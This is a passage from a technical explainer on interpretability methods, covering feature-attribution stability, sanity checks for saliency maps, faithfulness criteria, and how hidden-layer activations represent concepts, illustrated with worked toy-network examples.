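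The four-line proof assumes that for any two correlated features, one model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. The proof is correct but nearly restates its assumption, since one list can't match two lists that disagree. It does not use correlation or accuracy, and would work for any two features that two models rank differently.

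The argument therefore depends on whether equally good models disagree about which feature scores higher. Caraker and colleagues argue that they must if two features play exactly the same role in the data and the training procedure has no built-in preference between them. Each feature is then equally likely to score higher, so two retrained models disagree half the time. This requires that training almost never gives the two features exactly equal scores, and they call their argument for that step informal. Real features also rarely play exactly the same role.

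For the importance ranking of two features to be unstable across models, the features must be similar in importance as well as correlated. One experiment used 50 models, each a sum of many small decision trees, trained on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. Two size measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in the ranking in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2%.

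For neural networks on the same data, 87% of feature pairs were unstable, meaning they swapped in more than 10% of comparisons. The figure for the tree models was 37%. Sampling error in the SHAP values explains little of this, since recomputing the scores of one fixed network with different background samples made 11% of pairs unstable. A larger problem is that each model in the main experiments had its own split of the data into training and test cases. With the data fixed, the figure for the tree models fell from 37% to 23%. The paper gives no such correction for the neural networks, so the 87% probably overstates the effect of retraining alone.

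The manuscript is dated May 2026, describes its three authors as independent researchers, and names no journal or conference, so it has apparently not been peer reviewed. Its introduction misreports earlier work by stating that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although Shapley values have both properties. The researchers checked 305 theorems and lemmas with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, which exposed two inconsistencies in their original assumptions. Such a check can confirm that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that real training satisfies those assumptions.

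Other evidence supports the narrower observation that scores change with retraining. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), scores from networks trained with different random seeds had a correlation of only 0.52. The study invokes the axiom of implementation invariance, which requires networks that compute the same function to receive the same scores. But equally accurate networks need not compute the same function, so the scores may have differed because the networks did. Even so, a researcher cannot rely on one network's heatmap to learn which part of the heartbeat indicates a disease.

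Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the SHAP values of 25 or more retrained models and reporting a tie where the average shows no clear difference. For the pair of size measurements, averaging 25 models reduced the swaps only from 45% to 30%. They report no swaps with 50 models, but they had only 50 in total, so every average of 50 would have been the same. Their own formula gives about 120 as the number of models needed. The averaged scores describe what this kind of model tends to learn, so a developer who wants to know why the deployed network made a particular decision still needs that network's own scores.

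They also suggest reporting one total for each group of correlated features. In the duplicate example, both models then give the pair the same total, 0.5. Their experiments on artificial data also provide some support for this approach. At a correlation of 0.9, features from the same group swapped places in 48% of comparisons, and features from different groups in fewer than 2%.

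## How attributions are tested against the model

Different methods score x1 in the small network as −1, 0 or 1 because they measure different things, so knowing every weight does not settle which score is right. Nobody can follow a trained network's calculation well enough to check a score by hand. Researchers therefore test attributions indirectly, and each test relies on an assumption that may not hold. They compare the attributions with those from a scrambled copy of the network, measure the effect of altering the input, or design a task so that they know which features matter.

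### Scrambling the network

An explanation of a neural network should at least change when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this requirement in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

The weight test replaces trained weights with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers cumulatively from output to input, recomputing the heatmap for the same image after each step. They also randomised individual layers while leaving the others trained. For the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it fitted more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network has memorised its training images and does no better than chance on new ones. If its heatmaps match those of a properly trained network, the maps can't be showing what the properly trained network learned about how images relate to labels.

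"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses four measures to decide whether two maps match. Two are rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels by score, one using the signed scores and the other their absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and the fourth compares the directions of edges.

The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests, and Adebayo and colleagues count these methods as passing. In the weight test, the maps from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, hardly changed however much of the network was random. In the label test, guided backpropagation's maps changed somewhat but still covered most of the digit, so a viewer could have found them plausible. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces output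 strikingly like some of these maps.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. For one photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when the signs of the scores were ignored, but it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized when the signs were included.

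The small network shows how this can happen. Here are its scores at x1 = 1, x2 = 2 with the original output weights and with two arbitrary replacements:

| Output weights | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and −1 (original) | (−1, 3) | (−1, 6) |
| −1 and 2 | (5, −3) | (5, −6) |
| 1 and −2 | (−5, 3) | (−5, 6) |

With output weights of −1 and 2, both gradient-times-input scores change sign, so the features swap places when ranked by signed score. When ranked by absolute score, x2 still comes first, partly because its input value is twice that of x1. Multiplying by the input makes the same image appear in both maps. This effect is strongest for images with a black background, since black pixels score zero whatever the weights.

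The outcome also depends on which random weights are drawn. With output weights of 1 and −2, even the signed ranking stays the same. The draw matters less in a network with millions of weights, but attributions from a random network can still reflect the input. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Nie and colleagues suggesting that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, which it can do with random weights too.

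The result also depends on the similarity measure. On the large photo classifier, Inception v3, the maps from Grad-CAM and the two failing methods changed least when measured by SSIM. Grad-CAM therefore passes only if other measures are given more weight than SSIM.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of task can determine the test's result. For example, a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. A trained network's map should highlight the digit, but a random network's map may highlight it too because nothing else is there. The two maps would then be similar even if the attribution method were sound.

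Yona and Greenfeld treat the task as a confounder, since it determines both what the network learns and which images the test uses. They argue that the comparison should cover several tasks in which the same image could occur. In one such task, they cut the bottom half off about half of the digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from cut ones. On whole digits, this network's guided backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network.

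This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the model. But the evidence is example maps for only two methods, and does not overturn the original finding for ordinary tasks. A developer with an ordinary photo classifier may still be unable to tell from these maps whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the requirement may be too weak to help choose between methods, which seems right. For example, a picture that displayed the network's weights as coloured dots would change with every randomisation but explain nothing.

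### Deleting features and keeping them

If the highest-scoring features matter, removing them should lower the output, and keeping only them should preserve it. DeYoung and colleagues defined two measures on this basis for text in 2020:

```
comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top features)    higher is better
sufficiency       = f(x) − f(the top features alone)        lower is better
```

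Suppose an explanation of the small network names x2 as the top feature. Removing x2 takes the output from 5 to −1, so comprehensiveness is 6. Keeping only x2 gives 4, so sufficiency is 1. An explanation that named x1 would have a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 6, which is worse on both measures. Removal effects, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all rank x2 first, so they get identical results here. They disagree on whether x1 counted for or against the output, but a test that uses only the ranking cannot settle that.

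Deletion and insertion tests repeat the measurement with more and more features. Samek and colleagues replaced 9 × 9 pixel regions of an image with random values, highest-scoring regions first, and averaged the drop in the class score over all steps. They called this average the area over the perturbation curve. An insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in order of score, highest first. If the ranking is good, the class score recovers quickly. The deletion gaps in the earlier comparison of relevance-propagation variants come from tests of this kind.

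All these tests rely on the assumption that a network's output for a damaged input shows how it handles an intact one. Suppose x1 and x2 are equal in every case in the data, and a network computes x1 + 5·(x1 − x2), which equals x1 in all those cases. At (1, 1) the output is 1, but deleting x2 raises it to 6. If the network had −5 in place of 5, it would give the same output on every real case, but deleting x2 would lower the output to −4. Each result correctly describes the network's function, but only on a kind of input that training never covered.

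Retraining is one way to stop a network's unfamiliarity with damaged images from distorting a deletion test. In ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues published in 2019, the researcher deletes the top-ranked pixels from the training images, trains a new network on what is left and measures how far its accuracy falls. However, the test then examines a different network from the one the scores explain. Suppose input x2 duplicates input x1 and the original network uses only x1, so an accurate explanation ranks x1 first. When x1 is removed, the new network can use x2 and lose no accuracy, which makes the accurate explanation look worthless. The deletion can also reveal the label. If a method marks exactly the pixels of a handwritten 7 and the researcher paints them grey, the grey pixels still form a 7 that the new network can learn to recognise.

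### Planting the answer

A researcher can also design a task in which a successful network has to use certain features. Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to images of digits. They trained one network to identify which shape, if any, had been added and another to identify the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

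They did the same with pairs of small photographs. One photograph came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The label was always the class of the photograph from the first group. In their example maps, the trained network had positive scores only on the espresso, while a random network and one not trained on this task had positive scores on both photographs.

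This kind of test assumes that the network uses only what the designer intended. That assumption is more plausible for a network with 99% accuracy than for the photo network, which reached only about 77%. The photo network could also use the baboon, by recognising that it belongs to the other group and ruling out that half of the image. A map that highlighted both photographs might then be correct and still fail the test. The Lorenz-63 experiment had a similar problem, because a network with nearly perfect forecasts did not always have the sensitivities of the true equations. Planting only features that are related to the label is also unsafe. In the camera example, an accurate model needed the lamp sensor, even though the sensor had no relation to the object's brightness.

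Even when the assumption holds, a test with a planted object can show only whether the map marks the right place, not whether the sizes of the scores are correct.

### When the criteria disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare sufficiency and comprehensiveness with a third criterion, infidelity. Yeh and colleagues introduced infidelity in 2019 to measure how well the scores predict the size of a change in output:

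```
infidelity = average over changes I of [ scores · I − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ]²
```

Here "scores · I" multiplies each feature's score by the change in that feature and adds up the results. Lower infidelity is better.

To show that the three criteria can conflict, Shanklin and colleagues constructed a function of four features that are either on or off. Its output is 20 when all four are on. Switching off features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compared three explanations, using these single removals for infidelity and the two highest-scoring features for the other criteria:

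| Scores | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Features 1 and 2 have the largest effects when removed one at a time, but keeping only those two gives an output of 1, whereas keeping only features 2 and 3 gives 7. Each pair is therefore the best explanation by one criterion. The function isn't especially strange, since switching a feature on never lowers the output.

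A constructed function proves that such conflicts are possible, but not that they are common. For real networks, Shanklin and colleagues cite Tomsett and colleagues, who applied reliability tests from psychology to several metrics for saliency maps and found that the metrics did not measure the same thing.

Shanklin and colleagues describe eight existing criteria by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve, for instance, differ only in their altered inputs. Other criteria test different properties. Infidelity tests whether scores predict changes in the output, comprehensiveness whether the output depends on the top features, and sufficiency whether those features can support the output alone. For the car detector that needs only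 one of two headlights, naming a single headlight gives a perfect sufficiency of 0. Comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst possible value for this detector, because removing the named headlight leaves the other, which is enough to detect the car.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that more accurate measurement cannot remove these conflicts, because a list of scores does not specify whether its top features are supposed to be necessary, sufficient or only the most influential individually. An explanation can be accurate only relative to a claim of this kind. They recommend choosing a criterion that suits how the explanation will be used, then reporting the choices and the reasons for them.

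American lenders must send rejected applicants a notice stating the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons by Shapley value, with an approved applicant as the baseline. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the model's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The first two factors have Shapley values of 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the credit-use figure was a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

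Removal effects are not a general solution either, because of the saturation problem. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice supports a baseline close to the threshold for approval, but does not settle how to treat interactions. An auditor who follows their approach can therefore end up with a well-documented choice between criteria but no decisive reason for it.

### Training a model to handle the test

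Instead of looking for a deletion that an existing model can handle, one can train a model to handle deletions. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, include this idea in their definition of faithfulness. For a stated set of interventions and a stated tolerance, an attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions:

```
agreement:  | observed change in output − change predicted from the scores | ≤ tolerance
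validity:   training exposed the model to the altered states, or explicitly prepared it for them
```

By this definition, deleting words from an ordinary language model's input usually fails the validity criterion. A gradient may fail the agreement criterion when the change is large.

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs trained an 8-billion-parameter language model called Steerling-8B to meet the definition. Most language models learn to predict the next token, but Steerling learned to fill in text in which a special mask token had replaced a random share of the tokens. When the team later trained it to follow instructions, they masked the users' messages as well as the answers, so that it would still see prompts with missing words. Because Steerling saw so many masked tokens in training, the mask token is a much better baseline for it than a list of zeros would be for an ordinary model.

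This largely ensures validity when one masks a token, but agreement is less certain. Madsen and colleagues define a token's score as the drop in the logit when the mask replaces it, but they compute the scores with Integrated Gradients, using the mask as the baseline. If only one token moves along the path, the two quantities are equal apart from approximation error, and masking the token and rerunning the model would be simpler. If all the tokens move together, as in the usual version, the quantities can differ, as they do for x1, which has a removal effect of 1 and an Integrated Gradients score of −1.

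The path from the mask's vector to the token's vector runs through mixtures of the two. Masking during training covers only the two ends of this path, though Madsen and colleagues describe it as a path of states the model was trained on. None of the four interpretability measures they report for the model compares a token's score with the effect of masking that token.

Steerling also has a module just before the output that rewrites the final activation vector as a sum of directions for more than 33,000 named concepts, about three times as many unnamed directions, and a remainder. Each logit is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so it splits exactly into one term per direction plus a term for the remainder. Removing a concept's term changes the logit by exactly that term if the others stay fixed, so the attribution matches the effect of removal by construction.

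The names can be wrong even when the arithmetic is exact. An AI judge gave a score of 3.81 out of 5 for how well the named concepts matched the tokens they promote. After instruction training, the concept terms made up 89% of the total size of the logit's terms, but this figure includes unnamed directions. During that training, a measure of statistical dependence between the named and unnamed parts rose from 1.55 to 2.86, which means they had become harder to separate.

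The best evidence that training for an intervention helps comes from steering, which adds a concept's direction to the hidden layers to make the model write about that concept. When the model was trained without steering, steering it reduced the quality of its text, and some of the rarer concepts never became active at any steering strength. Compared with an otherwise identical training run, adding short periods of training with steering raised text quality under steering from 0.99 to 1.14 on a scale from 0 to 2, but raised the presence of the intended concept only from 1.21 to 1.24 on the same scale.

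In results reported by its developer, Guide Labs, Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks before instruction training, against 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, against 27.9% to 55.4% for five such models. Guide Labs says the models in the first comparison used 2 to 16 times as much training computation, so the gap could come from that difference, the interpretability requirements or both. In the company's smaller experiments with and without the concept module, the module caused only a small, fixed shift in how performance improves with computation.

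### What a pass allows one to say

Passing a test supports claims about the kind of change the test made. In the four-feature example, the scores (12, 3, 2, 1) have zero infidelity when features are removed one at a time, because they are the measured effects of those removals. They predict a drop of 2 + 1 = 3 when features 3 and 4 are removed together, but the actual drop is 19, an error that the zero infidelity does not reveal.

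An attribution method can score well on average over a thousand photographs and still give bad explanations for some of them. When a particular prediction is important, it is safer to repeat the test on that input, which usually takes only a few more runs of the model.

The evidence could support the claim that, for photographs like those tested, blurring the ten highest-scoring regions lowers the logit for "woodpecker" more than blurring ten random regions does. This supports using the map to find regions that affect the prediction when blurred, but it doesn't show what the network recognised in them.

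## What it means for an activation to represent a concept

To find out what a network recognised in an important region, researchers look for concepts in its hidden layers. They often report that a unit or a layer "represents" a concept such as "striped", which can mean at least four things:

- Response: a unit's activation tends to be higher when the concept is present. The evidence is a comparison of its activations on examples with and without the concept.
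- Decodability: someone who sees only a layer's activations can work out whether the concept is present. The evidence is a classifier that does so on new examples.
- Use: the network's output depends on the concept through those activations. The evidence is an intervention on the activations that changes the output.
- Purity: the activation carries information about that concept and nothing else. The evidence is a failure to find anything else in it, so it is never complete.

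The small network shows how these claims differ. Its hidden units are h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(3·x1 − x2), and its output is 2·h1 − h2. If x1 and x2 are the brightness of a left and a right pixel, one possible concept is "the left pixel is brighter". The unit h2 responds to this concept, since it rises with the left pixel and falls with the right one. But we cannot always tell from h2 alone which pixel is brighter. It is 1 for the pixels (1, 2), where the right one is brighter, and 0.9 for (0.4, 0.3), where the left one is. With both units, we can decode the concept perfectly, because the left pixel is brighter exactly when h2 is larger than h1. Neither h2's response nor this decoding shows that the output uses the concept, because that depends on the output weights. The unit h2 is also not pure, because doubling the brightness of both pixels doubles h2 without changing which pixel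 is brighter.

Philosophers make similar distinctions. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish the information in an internal state from its usefulness for a task, its format and its actual use. The signals leaving the retina, for example, contain information about which objects are in view, but not in a form that a simple readout could extract. In the broadest sense of representation that Baker and colleagues describe, a state only has to carry information, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets a higher standard. A state represents something if the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state has a causal role in that behaviour. For example, someone navigating with a street map uses its information about streets, but not the information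 it also carries about the ink available at the printer's. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, requires that a unit respond to the concept and that removing or altering the unit change the concept's role in the prediction.

None of these accounts requires purity, but it matters in practice because, without it, one can't infer from an active stripe unit that the network has detected stripes.

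### Measuring what a unit responds to

Network Dissection compares the units of a convolutional network with images in which people have outlined objects, parts, materials and other concepts. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, first find the threshold that a unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all image positions. The positions above it form the unit's region. The overlap score, called intersection over union (IoU), compares this region with the outlined one, using totals over all the images:

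```
IoU = positions in both regions / positions in at least one of them
```

Suppose the images have 10,000 positions in total, so the unit's region contains 50. Airplanes cover 150 positions, including 30 of the unit's 50. The score is 30 / (50 + 150 − 30) = 0.18. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept if its score is above 0.04, so this one is an airplane detector.

Freiesleben objects that this cut-off is surprisingly low and that even the best examples shown scored only about 0.3. In the example, an overlap of 8 positions would be enough to pass, since 8/192 = 0.042, even though the unit's other 42 strongest activations would lie elsewhere. But the score can also be low because the unit's region has a fixed size. If sky covers 2,000 positions, a unit whose 50 strongest activations all lie on sky scores 50/2,000 = 0.025 and fails.

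A unit can also have a low overlap score and still detect a concept fairly well. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, without any labels for airplanes. One unit had an IoU of only 0.09 with airplanes, yet a simple threshold on its peak activation distinguished airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where 50% is chance. The overlap score measures how well a unit outlines an object, which is harder than detecting that the object is present.

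Single units seem to match more concepts than random mixtures of units do, at least in some networks. In 2017, Bau and colleagues rotated the activation space of a 256-unit layer, which replaced each activation with a random mixture of all of them. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. It contained the same information, since the next layer could undo the rotation and produce the same outputs. So training had aligned some concepts with single units, although the network's accuracy did not require it.

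Many units respond to several unrelated things. Freiesleben discusses one such unit, for which Chris Olah and colleagues generated images that activate it as strongly as possible. Depending on the starting point, the images seemed to contain cat heads, car fronts or the bodies of bees. Nobody can tell from the unit's activation alone which of these the network has detected. Network Dissection can hide the problem, because it reports only the best-matching concept even when a unit passes the cut-off for several.

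One concept can also correspond to many units. In one network, as many as 37 units matched "airplane". In *CE-FAM*, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) found that the unit that best marks a concept varies from image to image, so they combined many feature maps into one map per concept. In a 50-layer network, about 23% of the combined map's activation fell inside the right object, compared with 20% for the better of two single-unit methods. For materials, the combined map did worse, at 15% against 17%. Combining units seems to help with some concepts, but these results don't show a large general advantage.

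### Decoding a concept from a layer

A probe is a small classifier that takes a layer's activations as input. The researcher trains the probe on examples labelled with the concept and leaves the network unchanged. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. In the small network, h2 − h1 with a threshold of zero is a perfect linear probe for "the left pixel is brighter". Its weights, (−1, 1), form a direction in the layer's activation space, and a concept activation vector is a direction of this kind.

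Probes for single concepts can be combined through an ontology, a list of concepts with logical rules that connect them. de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (2021), trained three networks to recognise three types of toy-like train drawings, each with about 99% accuracy. They then trained "mapping networks" to predict 11 concepts, such as "has a freight wagon", from the activations. Some mapping networks were linear probes and others had two small hidden layers. They combined the outputs with the ontology's rules to produce justifications, for example that a train is of type B because it is long and carries freight.

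The mapping networks generally did best on concepts that the ontology connects to the main network's task. "Has a reinforced car", which helps to define type A, reached 99.5% accuracy in the network for that type. "Has an open-roof car" is irrelevant to all three types, and no mapping network could extract it. With few labelled examples, mapping networks also tended to beat new classifiers trained directly on the pictures. This suggests that the relevant concepts were easier to extract from the main networks' activations than from the pictures themselves.

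One exception shows why decoding a concept from a network's activations is weak evidence that the network uses it. "Long train" is irrelevant to type C by the ontology's rules, but a mapping network could decode it from the type C network because most type C trains in the data were long. The type C network may have learned to detect length, or the mapping network may have predicted length from the type C network's classification. de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite warn that their justifications are plausible accounts, not necessarily the way the network reached its output.

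A probe can also succeed through its own learning. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure this in language models. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech from its activations. For the control task, the researcher gives every word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "cat" might always be 17. Nothing in the language model's training would lead it to encode these labels. If the probe predicts them correctly for words in its training data, the probe itself must have learned which label goes with which word.

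Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They found that a probe with a hidden layer learned the random labels almost as well as real parts of speech. A linear probe was about as accurate on the real task but much worse on the random one, so its success is stronger evidence about the activations. The train experiment has a partial control, because the same kinds of mapping network failed on open-roof cars. But a control task cannot show that the probe found the intended concept. Freiesleben notes that if basketballs are the only orange objects in the examples, a direction found for "basketball" may represent "orange" instead.

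Concept induction also uses an ontology, but it starts with a unit and searches for a description of what activates it. In *Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues collect the images that activate a unit to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activate it to 20% or less. A program then searches about two million classes derived from Wikipedia for a description that fits the first group and not the second. If a unit responds to cars, trucks and motorcycles but not to bicycles or pedestrians, the description might be "motor vehicle".

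To test a description, the researchers search for new images of it on Google and count how many activate the unit. They consider the label confirmed if at least 80% do. For a scene classifier with a layer of 64 units, they confirmed 32 labels. Three units from that layer show how much the results vary:

| Label | Images of the concept that activate the unit | Other images that activate it |
|---|---|---|
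| Crosswalk | 81.3% | 23.4% |
| Cars | 97.5% | 72.8% |
| Little bear, cabinet dresser | 0% | 54.9% |

The "cars" label counts as confirmed, but the unit's activation is weak evidence that an image shows a car. If half the images in a collection show cars, knowing that the unit is active raises the probability of a car from 50% to only 57%. For the crosswalk unit, the same calculation gives 78%. A further test on new images found no clear difference between the "cars" unit's activations for cars and for other things.

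The "little bear" label failed completely, although it sorted 96% of the original images correctly. This measure can be misleading when few images activate a unit strongly. With 4 images in the high group and 96 in the low one, a description that fits no image would also sort 96% of them correctly.

### Removing or adding a concept

Testing whether a network uses a representation requires changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output. Bau and colleagues did this in 2020 by setting units of a scene classifier to zero. The four units whose individual removal most reduced accuracy on "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. With all four removed, out of 512 in the layer, the classifier's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important units for that class reduced it to 53.5%, close to chance, while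 accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Keeping those 20 and removing the other 492 left accuracy for ski resorts at 77.7%.

This result counters part of Freiesleben's case against concept units. Freiesleben cites earlier experiments in which removing units reduced accuracy for a class by only about 8% on average, and infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably have little effect. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) similarly reports that removing one unit hardly affects overall accuracy, although it significantly reduces accuracy for some classes. The ski-resort experiment shows that a small group can matter far more than any one member. But the researchers chose the group by its effect on accuracy, so the experiment shows that the classifier uses those units without showing that it uses them because they detect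 snow or trees.

Bau and colleagues removed 20 units that matched trees from a network that generates pictures of churches. More than half of the tree pixels disappeared, and the network filled in parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating 20 "door" units added doors to buildings but not to the sky. These changes match the concepts in the labels, which is much better evidence for the labels than a general loss of accuracy would be.

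If a concept is spread over many units, one can erase its direction instead. Let u be the direction, scaled to a length of 1, and a the activation vector. Erasure subtracts the part of a that lies along u, and adding a multiple of u strengthens the concept:

```
erase:  a − (a · u)·u
add:    a + s·u
```

At x1 = 1, x2 = 2, the small network's hidden activations are (3, 1). Erasing the direction (−1, 1), which decodes "the left pixel is brighter", changes them to (2, 2). The output, 2h1 − h2, falls from 5 to 2, so it depends on this direction. If the output were h1 + h2 instead, it would be 4 before and after the erasure, so it would not depend on this direction, even though the concept would be just as easy to decode.

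Even in this small example, only part of the drop of 3 is due to the concept. The pixels (1, 1) produce the activations (2, 2), so erasure has the same effect as making the pixels equal and also lowering their total brightness from 3 to 2. The pixels (1.5, 1.5) are equal and keep the original total, and their output is 3. Removing the difference accounts for a drop of 2, and the loss of brightness accounts for the other 1.

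Erasure may also leave some information about the concept in the activations. After erasure, each hidden unit equals 2·x1 as long as h2 was on. A bright left pixel is more likely to be the brighter one, so a new probe could still guess the concept better than chance. In a large network, the edited activations may also be unlike any that real inputs produce, as with deleted pixels. Researchers can erase a random direction by the same amount and compare the results. An unchanged output is also inconclusive, because other units may supply the same information, just as one headlight was enough for the car detector.

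Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, tried to measure how unnatural an activation vector becomes when a concept is removed from it. They made collages of four small photographs and removed the contribution of one photograph's concept from the network's final activation vector. They used concept directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained without concept labels. In one vision transformer, the edited vectors scored 0.76 for distance from real data, compared with 1.22 to 1.52 when that photograph was painted over or blurred instead.

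This is only modest reassurance, since an edit that did nothing would also stay close to real data. But the edits did have an effect. When two collages shared a concept, removing it from one of them lowered their cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way) in 91% to 95% of pairs. No later layers process the final vector, so the experiment shows which concepts affect the similarity score, not which ones a classifier uses to choose a class.

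### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

In a concept bottleneck model, each unit in a layer close to the output is assigned a named concept, and training pushes its activation towards people's labels for that concept. As Kuroki and Yamasaki describe it, the model then predicts the class from a weighted sum of these units. These units are the final layer's only input, so the model must use any concept whose weight is not zero, but the training does not guarantee purity.

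Suppose a bird classifier has a unit for "red crown" that outputs a probability. It gives 0.9 for one red-crowned species and 0.8 for another. Both values count as "yes", so the unit is perfectly accurate by the usual test. Yet the final layer can tell the two species apart by checking whether the value is above 0.85. The unit's exact value then carries information about other features, such as the beak, even though it is supposed to describe only the crown.

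Anita Mahinpei and colleagues reported this problem, called leakage, in 2021. It is most likely when the chosen concepts are not enough to identify the classes, because leakage then improves accuracy. It also undermines one of the main advantages of these models, that a person can correct a concept and see the prediction change. If someone confirms the red crown by raising 0.8 to 1, the model may switch to the other species, even though the correction adds no new information about the bird. Rounding each value to 0 or 1 before the final layer prevents this particular leak but may lower accuracy. Patterns of errors in the rounded values could still carry some extra information.

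### Whether concepts are directions

Linear probes and erasure along a single direction both assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that moving further along it means more of the concept. There is good reason to expect this, because each unit in the next layer first computes a weighted sum of the activations. This sum measures how far the activations extend along one direction, so the network can easily use a concept stored this way.

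The success of linear probes supports the assumption, as do Roberts and colleagues' experiments, in which subtracting a direction usually had the expected effect. Roberts and colleagues also predicted similarity scores from a weighted sum of the measured concept effects, which explained more than 87% of the variation. These results show that many concepts have useful directions, but not that every concept does or that a direction captures everything about a concept.

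Some concepts can't be read along a single direction in the space of the features that define them. For example, let two numbers record whether each headlight is on (1) or off (0). "Exactly one headlight is on" is true for (1, 0) and (0, 1) but false for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and no weighted sum with one threshold separates the true cases from the false ones. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite consider linear classifiers generally insufficient for the concepts in an ontology, which is why some of their mapping networks had hidden layers. But a more flexible probe might be computing the concept from simpler features. Its success could mean that the layer stores the concept in a nonlinear form, or only that the layer stores whether each headlight is on.

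Joshua Engels and colleagues found a different kind of exception in language models in 2024. The activations for the days of the week lie on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. A single direction can't preserve this order, because it would put the first and last days at opposite ends. Interventions on the circle suggested that the models use it to calculate with days. The circle counts against the idea of one direction per concept, but two directions are enough to describe it because it lies in a plane.

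Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024), in *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, represent concepts as regions rather than directions. They record which units are on and which are off for a given image, then find the 5 to 10 training images with the most similar pattern. They pick about 9 to 15 units whose states are the same in all these images and rarest in other images. Every image that shares those states belongs to the region. One region contained photographs labelled "oboe", "stage" and "cocktail shaker", which they describe as showing a person with a stick.

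In the small network, the state of h2 divides the inputs in a similar way, and increasing x1 lowers the output where h2 is on but raises it where h2 is off. The same can happen with a concept direction in a deep network, because units in the later layers also switch on and off. A direction that raises the logit for "zebra" in one image may therefore lower it in another, even if it represents stripes in both.

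## Measuring a class's sensitivity to a named concept

Moving along a concept direction can affect the logit differently in different images, so a claim about zebras in general has to be tested on many photographs. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures the share of a class's images in which a small step along a concept's direction would raise the class's logit. The user defines the concept with example images, so TCAV works even for concepts that aren't among the network's training labels.

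### From example images to a score

To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", the user collects a few dozen images of striped things and a set of random images. The user runs both sets through the network and records one layer's activation vector a for each image. The user then trains a linear probe to separate the two groups. The probe labels an image "striped" if w · a is above a threshold b and "random" if it is below.

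The boundary consists of all activation vectors a for which w · a equals b. In a layer with two units, it is a straight line. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the striped side. Scaling w to length 1 gives the concept activation vector (CAV) for "striped" in that layer, written v below.

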